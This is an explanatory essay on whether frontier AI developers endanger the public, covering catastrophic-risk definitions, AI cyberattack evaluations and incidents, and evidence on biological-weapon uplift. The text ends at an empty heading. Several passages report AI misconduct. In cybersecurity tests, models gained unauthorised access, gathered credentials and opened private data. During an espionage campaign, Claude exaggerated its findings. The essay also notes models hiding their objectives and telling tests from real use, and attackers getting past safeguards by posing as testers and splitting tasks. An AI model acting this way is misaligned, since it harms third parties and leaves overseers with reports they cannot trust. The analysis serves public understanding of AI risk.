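# Why people who build and study frontier AI regard its developers as dangerous, and how they weigh that against commercial motives

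## What the accusation says, and the terms it uses

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest yet reached, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best known. Their models are general-purpose, so the same one can write software, answer graduate-level chemistry questions and, with access to a computer, carry out tasks under little supervision. For several years, people who build or study these models have accused the developers of endangering the public, and some still work for the companies they accuse.

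In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote in an open letter that "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Barrabi 2024, *DOOMSD(A.I.) ALERT*). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said the companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models behave as intended, backed Coxon, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. By November, employees at both Anthropic and OpenAI were voicing similar fears about unreleased models (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

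Others in the field think the alarm is misplaced. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers fears of an AI takeover overblown and is more worried about a few companies controlling what everyone reads. Some sceptics add that talk of doom could lead to rules that favour the largest companies over small ones. These people disagree about facts, but they also use "dangerous" to mean different things.

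California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines the basic terms in law. A model is "frontier" if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations. A "large" frontier developer is one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Computing power is easier to check than capability, but it is only a stand-in for it. The threshold leaves out computation at the moment of use, from which models increasingly gain ability, so a dangerous model could in principle fall below it. The legislature allowed for this by telling the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year.

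### From training to release

A model reaches the public in stages, and at each stage the developer makes a choice that affects how dangerous the model will be. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of evidence published before December 2025, describes the usual sequence, though the stages overlap in practice.

The developer first gathers and cleans an immense collection of text, images and other data, and can remove material that contains dangerous knowledge. During pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips then run for weeks or months, adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another, until the model captures broad patterns in the data. At this stage the developer decides what data to leave out and whether to begin training at all. Developing a leading system from scratch costs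 hundreds of millions of dollars, so a company that has paid for a training run has a strong reason to use the resulting model.

In post-training, the developer rewards some outputs and penalises others, and again chooses which to reward. A model acquires much of its skill at coding or mathematics at this stage, and also learns to refuse harmful requests.

The developer tests the model between rounds of post-training, including for dangerous abilities. Most leading companies have a frontier safety framework, a published policy on how they run such tests and act on the results. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework. A framework sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold still requires judgment. Bengio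 and colleagues warn that test results before release do not reliably predict risk in use, and that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. The developer reports its tests and safeguards in a system card published with the model.

A company may also use a model in its own work, before release or without ever releasing it, which is called internal deployment. The company chooses how many staff use the model, which systems it can reach and how much it does without supervision. These choices matter, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in the prospectus for its stock-market flotation, filed in October 2026, that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety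 research. Outsiders see little of this, but SB 53 requires a large developer to review its risk assessments before using a model extensively in-house and to regularly send the state a summary of the risks from such use.

The last large decision is whether and how to release the model. A developer can add safeguards, which are any measures against harmful use or behaviour. These include trained refusals, monitoring, and classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests or answers and block dangerous ones. The developer can also limit the riskiest abilities to vetted users such as security teams, which is known as trusted access. Or it can publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then run and alter the model, the safeguards are easier to remove, and the developer can never recall it. If the model stays closed, the developer can keep monitoring how people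 use it and can correct or withdraw it.

### Three ways for a developer to be dangerous

Someone who calls a developer dangerous may mean that other people can misuse its product, that the company's own systems and conduct do harm, or that competition between developers raises the danger whatever any one of them intends. Any one of these accusations can be true of a company without the others being true.

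Misuse is harm that a person deliberately does with a model's help. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that in September 2025 Anthropic detected what it described as a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulating Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack roughly 30 targets around the world. A limited number of the intrusions succeeded. By Anthropic's own account, the hackers were directing the model, which remained under human control, and the company was trying to stop the attack.

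A developer's own systems can cause harm without anyone intending it. Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) describes one case in which a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then gathered further credentials, altered the system's settings and opened one person's private data. By Anthropic's account, nothing suggested that the models were pursuing any goal beyond the tasks it had set them. Vetting customers would not have prevented this, since no customer was involved. A more serious possibility of the same kind is loss of control, in which a system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it, in ways they cannot readily stop.

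Competition can cause harm even when no incident occurs. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support international work on pacing, which means deliberately slowing, but not stopping, the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, their reason was that no company or country can slow this growth alone.

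Even if nobody ever misused an Anthropic model and none ever misbehaved, each improvement would still give rival developers a reason to hurry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The company has unilaterally agreed to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access to its systems and records. But the commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a refusal to slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not get AI to improve AI.

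These dangers need different remedies. Better filters help against hackers but don't fix a badly contained test, and neither filters nor containment will slow a race.

### Hazard, risk and whose loss it is

A hazard is something that could cause harm, while a risk also includes how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A wet floor is a hazard, and the risk depends on how many people cross it and how hard they would fall. Much of the public argument treats hazards as if they were risks. Newspapers widely quoted the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from Anthropic's prospectus, but the statement that a technology "could pose" such risks identifies a hazard without specifying its probability. Companies going public commonly list a wide range of things that might go wrong, as the IPO expert Jay Ritter remarks in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.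 A danger's appearance on such a list is good evidence that the company has thought about it, but not that the company expects it to happen.

Expected harm is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. A one-in-a-hundred chance of dropping a $500 phone into a lake is an expected loss of $5. People can estimate the probability of losing a phone from past cases, but there is no such record of AI catastrophes. When the possible loss is enormous, a small disagreement about the probability becomes a very large disagreement about the expected harm. SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" without this calculation, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious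 crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control.

Uplift is how much better someone does a harmful task with a model than with other available means, such as internet search. A model has no single uplift figure because the
 amount depends on who is using it and for what. Similarly, satellite navigation helps a newcomer to a city a great deal but adds almost nothing for a veteran taxi driver.

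Marginal risk is the danger that a release adds to what exists already or would come anyway from others. A sixth bar on a street of five, for example, adds little to the noise. Developers can use this reasoning to defend a release, and the result depends heavily on the comparison they choose. SB 53 excludes from "catastrophic risk" any information that people can already find in substantially similar form, but only if they can find it somewhere other than in another foundation model (the law's term for a broadly trained, adaptable model). A developer therefore can't use this exclusion just because a rival's chatbot already gives out the same information. The restriction makes sense because if every company measures its new model against what its competitors already sell, each release looks nearly harmless while the total danger grows.

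An externality is a harm that a decision causes to people other than those who make it and profit from it. For example, someone might enjoy throwing a late party that keeps the neighbours awake.

### The argument, premise by premise

With these terms the accusation becomes an argument that one can test:

1. Frontier models can add materially to someone's power to do great harm, or can do such harm themselves.
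2. Safeguards do not remove that danger.
3. The developer gains from speed and bears only part of the harm.
4. Nothing outside the company reliably corrects this.

Therefore the developer will take more risk than the public would accept.

**The power to do harm.** Evidence for this premise would include attacks that would have failed without AI, and trials in which people with a model do better at a dangerous task, or a harmless imitation of one, than people with only a search engine. The premise would be weaker if such trials showed no difference, or if the real obstacle were something text cannot supply, such as materials or laboratory skill. Bengio and colleagues found criminals and state-associated groups already using AI in cyber operations. They could not say how far material barriers still hold back people trying to make biological weapons, and they judged that the systems of 2025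 lacked the abilities needed for loss of control in its full sense. Hubinger told reporters that the risk from current models is low. He fears the successors that AI systems will help to build, so the record of current models can neither prove nor refute his view.

**Safeguards.** Few dispute that safeguards can fail. Amodei grants that nobody can reduce the risks to precisely zero, but claims that the right choices can make them "very small". Anthropic has warned investors that people may circumvent its classifiers and monitoring, or that these may go out of date or be switched off by accident. The disagreement is over how much risk remains. It looks larger when outsiders repeatedly extract dangerous help from a protected model, and smaller when determined experts fail to do so after weeks of trying. Bengio and colleagues find that attacks on safeguards have become harder, but that users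 still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects its ability to measure how well its models are aligned (whether they pursue what their makers intend) may decline as models get better at concealing their objectives. That would make reassuring test results worth less, which favours the accusers.

**Who gains and who bears the losses.** The accusation assumes that developers gain from pushing ahead while others bear much of the damage. Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there, named commercial pressure as one reason companies push ahead. Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover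 a catastrophic AI incident. Victims would bear any losses beyond the company's insurance and assets, though the developer could also lose customers, damage its reputation and be sued by the injured. The premise would be weaker if courts made developers pay for most of the damage, or if companies regularly gave up large sums for safety, as Amodei says Anthropic has done at many points. It would be stronger if companies launched models over the objections of their safety staff.

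**Correction from outside.** Federal screening of American models before release is voluntary, as TVW notes. California's SB 53 is mandatory. It requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But California State Assembly analysts point out that the bill sets no particular standard for what developers disclose. A company with a modest framework can satisfy the law by describing it honestly and following it. If a regulator, court or insurer had halted an unsafe release, that would be good evidence against this premise.

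Amodei offers a different kind of counter-evidence, that competition can improve safety when companies copy a rival's safety practices. He calls this the race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in it. If he is right, competition offsets some of the harm it causes. But the evidence is his own recollection, and he calls the opposite effect, the race to the bottom, "very real".

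Someone could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion, because it depends on companies mostly following their incentives. A board that gave strangers' lives as much weight as its revenue would not behave as the argument predicts. The conclusion also depends on how much danger the public would accept. If AI brings new medicines, most of the benefit will go to people who own no shares in the developer, and if asked, they might accept more danger than the developer's critics suppose.

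## Cyberattacks: what the models add to an attacker's power

Breaking into a computer network usually takes several stages. An attacker gets in through a weak point in the websites, servers and accounts that an organisation exposes to the internet. They then gain wider permissions and move from machine to machine until they reach something worth stealing or shutting down. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has looked at how these attacks begin. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, four routes accounted for 88% of incidents at large organisations: flaws in public-facing software, phishing (messages that trick people into giving access), misuse of genuine accounts, and weaknesses in remote-access services.

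A model can help an attacker at every stage. During the search, the main gain is scale. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that skilled attackers used to be scarce and saved their attention for valuable targets. AI agents can comb through an ordinary firm's forgotten web pages and home-made applications as well. At the point of entry, a model supplies skill, since it can write a persuasive message, or code that exploits a flaw, for someone who could not. Inside the network, it adds persistence, because it can work out why one attempt failed and try another, for hours if necessary. Speed matters most at the end, because defenders have no time to react if an intruder goes from first foothold to stolen data in minutes.

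AI models mainly save state hackers time, while novices also gain skills they lacked. Cheaper attacks also make smaller targets worth attacking. Suppose an attack on a small company has a one-in-twenty chance of earning $10,000. The expected return is $500, which is too little to pay a specialist for two days but easily covers $100 of computing.

### Measuring how far a model gets alone

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has tracked their hacking ability since 2023. Some of its tests are short tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

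AISI tracks progress by measuring the length of each task as the time a human expert would need for it. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. From each model's results it then calculates the length of task that the model would complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 that was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains. The slower rate multiplies the length by 2.8 in a year, and the faster one by nearly 6. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

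These figures are less precise than they look. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on those. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the tasks can no longer measure its limit. AISI also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), which keeps models comparable but understates what they can do. The trend seems more reliable than any single point on it. Leaving out any one model moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI gets a similar estimate of 4.2 months from software tests by METR, a research non-profit. AISI does not offer the curve as a forecast.

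A real attack requires many steps in a workable order, so AISI also builds ranges, simulated networks that a model must take over completely. "The Last Ones" imitates a small company's network and has 32 steps, from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had failed to do.

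Ten attempts are too few to rank models closely. If two equally capable models each succeeded a little under half the time, their totals would differ by three or more in about a quarter of such comparisons. Luck could therefore explain much of the rise from three successes to six, although the first completions of Cooling Tower are separate evidence of improvement. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI's later account gave 3 of 10. Results on the early ranges do show that models went from never finishing to sometimes finishing.

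### What "Critical" means

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts its models' hacking ability into levels. A model at the "High" level removes a bottleneck that limits how many attacks people can mount, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes two ways a model can reach the higher "Critical" level. It can find previously unknown flaws across well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

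OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical in September 2026, the first of its models to reach that level. The label describes what the model can do with suitable tools and access, and customers may not be able to use it that way. Testing by the security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, supports the view that Astra was a large step up. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's score was only 38%, but an attacker usually needs to find just one way into a system.

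In December, AISI published results from a closer test of the Critical definition, a new range called Zero Energy that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, gave it modern protections and, unlike in The Last Ones, planted no route through it. AISI gave the models one goal, to take control of the research section, and no instructions on how to do it. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

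Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that were not interrupted. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Luck is a poor explanation, since a model that usually succeeded three times in four would succeed twelve times in a row only about 3% of the time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure, and AISI wrote that it "was solved the first time we used it" (quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

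The combination of a hardened network, a broad goal and improvised methods comes close to the second way a model can qualify as Critical. Zero Energy therefore gives OpenAI's classification some independent support, since it comes from an organization that does not sell the model.

### From a simulated network to a real one

The most important thing these ranges lack is an active defender. The Last Ones had none, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI was watching for an intruder or trying to expel one. An attack that takes 15 hours gives an alert security team many chances to notice it. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, therefore said that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

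Zero Energy was also easier than its designers intended. A misconfiguration let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login credentials, so the test gives little evidence of whether they could have broken in from outside. AISI had switched off some Windows protections for technical reasons, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. Unlike most companies' networks, the test network was small and had no real users or cloud services. AISI plans to isolate the network's parts better and to run the next version from two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside.

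The test may also have understated what the models could do for an attacker, because bigger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance could have improved the results. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Real networks can also be easier to attack than the simulated one, because many have poorly maintained machines and insecure settings. Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British enterprise networks on their own, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly encounters.

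AISI ran these models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers can't do. It also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A model's success on its own is good evidence that it could help a novice, who couldn't have done the work at all, but much weaker evidence that it could help an expert, who might have succeeded anyway. Only a trial that compared similar teams with and without the model would measure how much it helps.

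### What attackers have done with AI

The best-known misuse of a frontier developer's product is the Claude Code espionage campaign mentioned earlier, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and labelled GTG-1002. The hackers posed as a legitimate security firm running tests and split the work into tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at a handful of decisions. It also admitted that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported obtaining login details that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

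Some security researchers doubted this account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, found it hard to believe that attackers could get so much more out of the model than everyone else does. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the hackers had invented nothing new. Critics also complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let other defenders check the story or look for the same intruders. These are good reasons to distrust the 80 to 90% figure, which comes from a company that benefits when people think its models are powerful, but weaker reasons to doubt that the campaign happened.

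A year later, there is evidence that doesn't depend on a developer's word. Much of it concerns agentic offensive frameworks, programs that connect a language model to ordinary hacking tools and let it plan an attack, read the results and adapt. Many began as legitimate tools for companies to test their own defences. The most notorious, ARTEX, appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. According to Microsoft's analysis, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*, the user defines the target, then some agents plan the work, others carry it out, and another reports back. Microsoft has seen Chinese and North Korean state groups use it.

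On 13 November the FBI warned that some ARTEX intrusions had gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, and that the framework let people with minimal expertise attack several targets at once. The bureau cited the theft of personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. The security company CrowdStrike separately attributed breaches of about 140 targets in 11 days to one Chinese group using ARTEX. That is nearly 13 a day, whereas GTG-1002 had only a few successes. The two counts come from different companies, which may define a breach differently, so comparing them does not measure progress, but they make it hard to call AI-assisted intrusion merely theoretical.

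Governments are among the victims. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. In late November, an attack led the UK's Department for Work and Pensions to take down its online welfare and pension services. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI had enabled the attack, while Downing Street said only that its speed and nature suggested this. Conventional automation can also produce fast, busy activity, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that the government's assessment is not a completed forensic finding. Pensions and benefits continued to be paid, and the department had at that point found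 no evidence that it had lost customers' data.

So far the agencies describe familiar kinds of attack, carried out faster and in greater numbers. CISA states in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that the frameworks change neither the techniques attackers use nor the vulnerabilities they target. The NCSC found attackers going after default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. This still counts as uplift, because an attacker who can try more systems will break into more of them. But it differs from the ability that Zero Energy measured, which was breaking into systems that someone had taken care to secure.

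The frontier developers can point to the FBI's finding that, on the ARTEX installations investigators analysed, the most common models were Chinese, above all the inexpensive DeepSeek Flash family. The FBI attributed their popularity to their balance of capability and cost, and to a lack of visible safeguards when the user calls the attack a security test. Most of this damage, then, probably did not require the best American models, and withdrawing them would not stop attacks on default passwords.

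This helps the developers' case less than it may seem to. ARTEX can also use frontier models, and stolen access keys let attackers reach services that would not knowingly take them as customers. Amazon's security researchers watched a campaign in which attackers used stolen keys to access AI that searched for more keys. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best ones by only four to seven months, so a company's tests of its newest model are a rough guide to what criminals may soon run themselves. If so, organisations with secure passwords and settings are in more danger than the present wave of attacks suggests, though the evidence for this comes from tests rather than incidents.

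### Who finds the flaw first

Developers answer that the same abilities help defenders. In August 2026, as Astra approached the Critical level, OpenAI argued that capable models should help defenders find and repair vulnerabilities before attackers reach them. There is a sound argument for this, since a software maker can examine its code before anyone else sees it, and fixing a flaw before release removes it for every customer. Attackers then have to find flaws that the maker missed.

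According to AISI, defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers used frontier models to look for faulty settings in their research platform. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that a joint government centre in Britain has explored using the same technology to protect public bodies. But these organisations have specialist staff and early access to the models, unlike most of the people who run old servers in hospitals or small factories.

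Once a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything, and then every organisation using the software has to install it. Publishing the fix can even help attackers for a while, because they can use it to locate the flaw on machines that haven't been updated. A model that speeds up discovery without speeding up installation could therefore leave some people worse off. The NCSC now tells organisations to deal with vulnerabilities in exposed systems within hours, not days. That may be impossible for a company with one part-time technician, and some older industrial equipment can't be updated at all.

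Many of the current attacks don't depend on software flaws, so patches can't stop them. A patch won't help, for example, if an administrator has kept the default password. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, blames years of postponed maintenance and a failure to adopt basic protections. Much of the problem is preventable in principle, but these organisations neglected the basics for years while the danger was growing, and it is optimistic to expect all of them to catch up in a few months.

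People who did nothing careless are also exposed. The FBI described a compromise involving customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service that gave attackers access to more than 2,250 other organisations connected to them. Florian Pouchet, of the consultancy Wavestone, considers companies in less regulated sectors the most exposed, because their security tends to be less mature. Attacks on energy and health care providers harm the public, who rely on these services but have no say in how the providers maintain their computers.

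Defenders have some advantages over today's AI attackers. Current frameworks trade stealth for speed, so they are likely to stumble into decoys, which are fake systems or credentials that no legitimate user would touch. Amazon's decoys recorded ARTEX agents at work for about a month. Decoys can also waste the agent's time and the attacker's money. Roth recommends that organisations remove every feature and connection they don't need, which leaves attackers with fewer targets.

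Slow decisions remain a weakness for defenders. Roth observes that an alert may arrive in seconds, but deciding whether to take a production system offline can still take an hour. In MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, John Harmon of the security company Elastic cites the company's finding that attackers use stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. He wants AI to sort alerts and prepare responses while people keep control of the critical decisions. That may well work, but the NCSC expects such defences to take time to mature.

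For now, attackers probably have the advantage wherever systems are poorly maintained, and defenders may have it where skilled staff can use the models on their own systems. The prediction that the models will favour defenders is strongest for software that its makers have thoroughly searched for flaws and repaired. It is much weaker for an organisation still running software it installed ten years ago.

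### The records that would settle it

Incident data could show whether that balance is changing, but most public figures don't count incidents. CISA did not say how many incidents it had handled or which agencies they had affected. The security company Infrawatch has found attack frameworks running on 8,105 machines, but that doesn't show how many attacks took place. Some of the installations may belong to legitimate testers, and a single busy one could be used to attack hundreds of organisations.

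The most useful record would count both attempted and successful intrusions, separately for large and small organisations. More attempts with no rise in successes would suggest that defences were keeping up. If successes rose only among organisations with weak passwords and neglected machines, the likely cause would be attackers' ability to keep trying with little effort, and the best remedy would be basic maintenance. A rise among well-defended organisations would be far more alarming, because it would resemble what happened with Zero Energy in the laboratory.

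The claim that defenders fix flaws before attackers exploit them could be tested by comparing dates. For each serious flaw, the relevant dates are when the software's maker learned of it, when the maker issued a fix, when half of the affected machines had installed the fix, when nine-tenths had, and when the first attack came. Defenders would be making progress if the last machines, and not just the best-run ones, got the fix before attacks began.

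Investigators would also have to record which model the attackers used, how they got it and what they could do before they had it. Breaches by experienced groups using a cheap open-weight model would be weak evidence against Anthropic or OpenAI. The case against a frontier company would be much stronger if people with no history of serious hacking were using its model to break into hardened networks.

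The NCSC's figures for the year to the end of August 2026 provide a baseline. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks and gave support in 337 cases, of which 80 were nationally significant. It reports that a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks began in September, so the next annual figures will allow a comparison of before and after. Total reports may rise simply because more people are looking for AI attacks, but this is less likely to increase the number of nationally significant incidents.

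## Biological weapons: what the evidence on uplift shows

Investigators can examine real cyberattacks to see what AI added, but biological attacks are extremely rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that no AI-enabled biological attack has happened yet. In October 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reported no public evidence that an AI agent had independently started a weapons project, obtained materials or released a pathogen. The evidence on biological uplift therefore comes from tests and experiments, most of which measure something much easier than making a weapon.

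### From intention to release

An attacker has to want to kill many people, know what to make and how to make it, obtain materials and equipment, do the laboratory work, and release the result so that it infects people. Failure at any of these steps ends the attempt. Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* gives the example of a seven-step plan in which each step has a 50% chance of working. The whole plan would succeed less than 1% of the time.

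A model that made one of those steps certain would only double the overall chance, to about 1.6%. Olvera therefore thinks an attack by an unskilled person would remain very unlikely even with help in planning, where models are most useful. But if a model raised the chance at every step from 50% to 70%, the overall chance would rise from 0.8% to about 8%, so the risk depends heavily on whether models help with one step or most of them. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent and that each is tried only once. In practice, someone who is good at one laboratory task is probably good at the next and can often repeat a step that failed, so a few able and patient people would do much better than the average.

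AI models have the least effect on whether people intend to carry out a biological attack. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that there is so little terrorism because most people don't want to commit it, and those who do rarely have the biological expertise. AI could still increase intention indirectly, if people who had dismissed an attack as beyond their abilities came to think it possible.

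Olvera observes in *Tacit Knowledge* that published research has described most of the relevant techniques for decades, which is why early sceptics thought a chatbot would help little more than a search engine. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, disagrees. He sees a stark difference between getting a complete answer to a typed question and searching for the pieces oneself, probably without success.

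A chatbot can't provide equipment or money, though it can help someone organise work they pay others to do. Releasing a pathogen poses separate engineering problems, which the main published trial did not cover. Most of the dispute is about the laboratory work between obtaining those resources and releasing the pathogen.

As with hacking, novices have more to gain than state-backed teams, because novices need help at every technical step. A trained biologist already has laboratory skills and may need advice only outside their speciality. A government weapons programme has specialists and facilities, and would gain most if a model contributed ideas its scientists would not have had.

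There is some evidence that trained people are trying to use AI to develop biological weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that multiple accounts were involved. "Could support" is cautious wording, since the same research can serve a vaccine or a weapon. The disclosure is Anthropic's own account and does not measure how much Claude helped.

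### What people and models can do on a screen

Some alarming accounts come from experts who test chatbots for AI companies. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said that one chatbot "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it", according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

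Relman's experience is good evidence that the safeguards on that chatbot were failing. It is weaker evidence of uplift, because he had no comparison group and he already knows what to ask and which answers to believe. A beginner might not be able to tell correct instructions from wrong ones.

The first generation of human studies, which included work by the research institute RAND and by OpenAI in 2024, introduced comparison groups. Participants made plans or looked up information but did no laboratory work, so the studies could at best measure help with knowledge. They also used models that are now long out of date. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review published in December 2024, found that research on AI and biological risk was at an early stage, often speculative, or limited in its methods and transparency.

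In April 2025 SecureBio and several academic partners published the Virology Capabilities Test, which they designed to come closer to measuring practical skill. Each of its 322 questions describes a laboratory problem, such as an experiment that has gone wrong, and the person or model must identify the most likely cause. SecureBio and its partners chose problems whose answers are hard to find online. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reports that virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%. By May 2026 the latest models were scoring between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of leading virologists, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

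A high score on this test removes one reason for reassurance, the belief that models knew textbooks but lacked practical know-how. But experts wrote the questions in technical language, whereas a novice would have to notice that something is wrong, describe it accurately and then carry out the remedy.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had expert scores for four of the sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

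Developers run their own trials too. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic tested how far the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon and had experts probe it for dangerous answers. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) records that the company could not rule out uplift at the level where its policy requires stronger protection, known as ASL-3, and so released the model with that protection. In June 2026, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 offered only limited uplift to people who could not otherwise make such weapons. A developer knows its model best and can test it before release, but it also profits from a reassuring result. Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 is more credible because it went against that interest.

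### The laboratory trial

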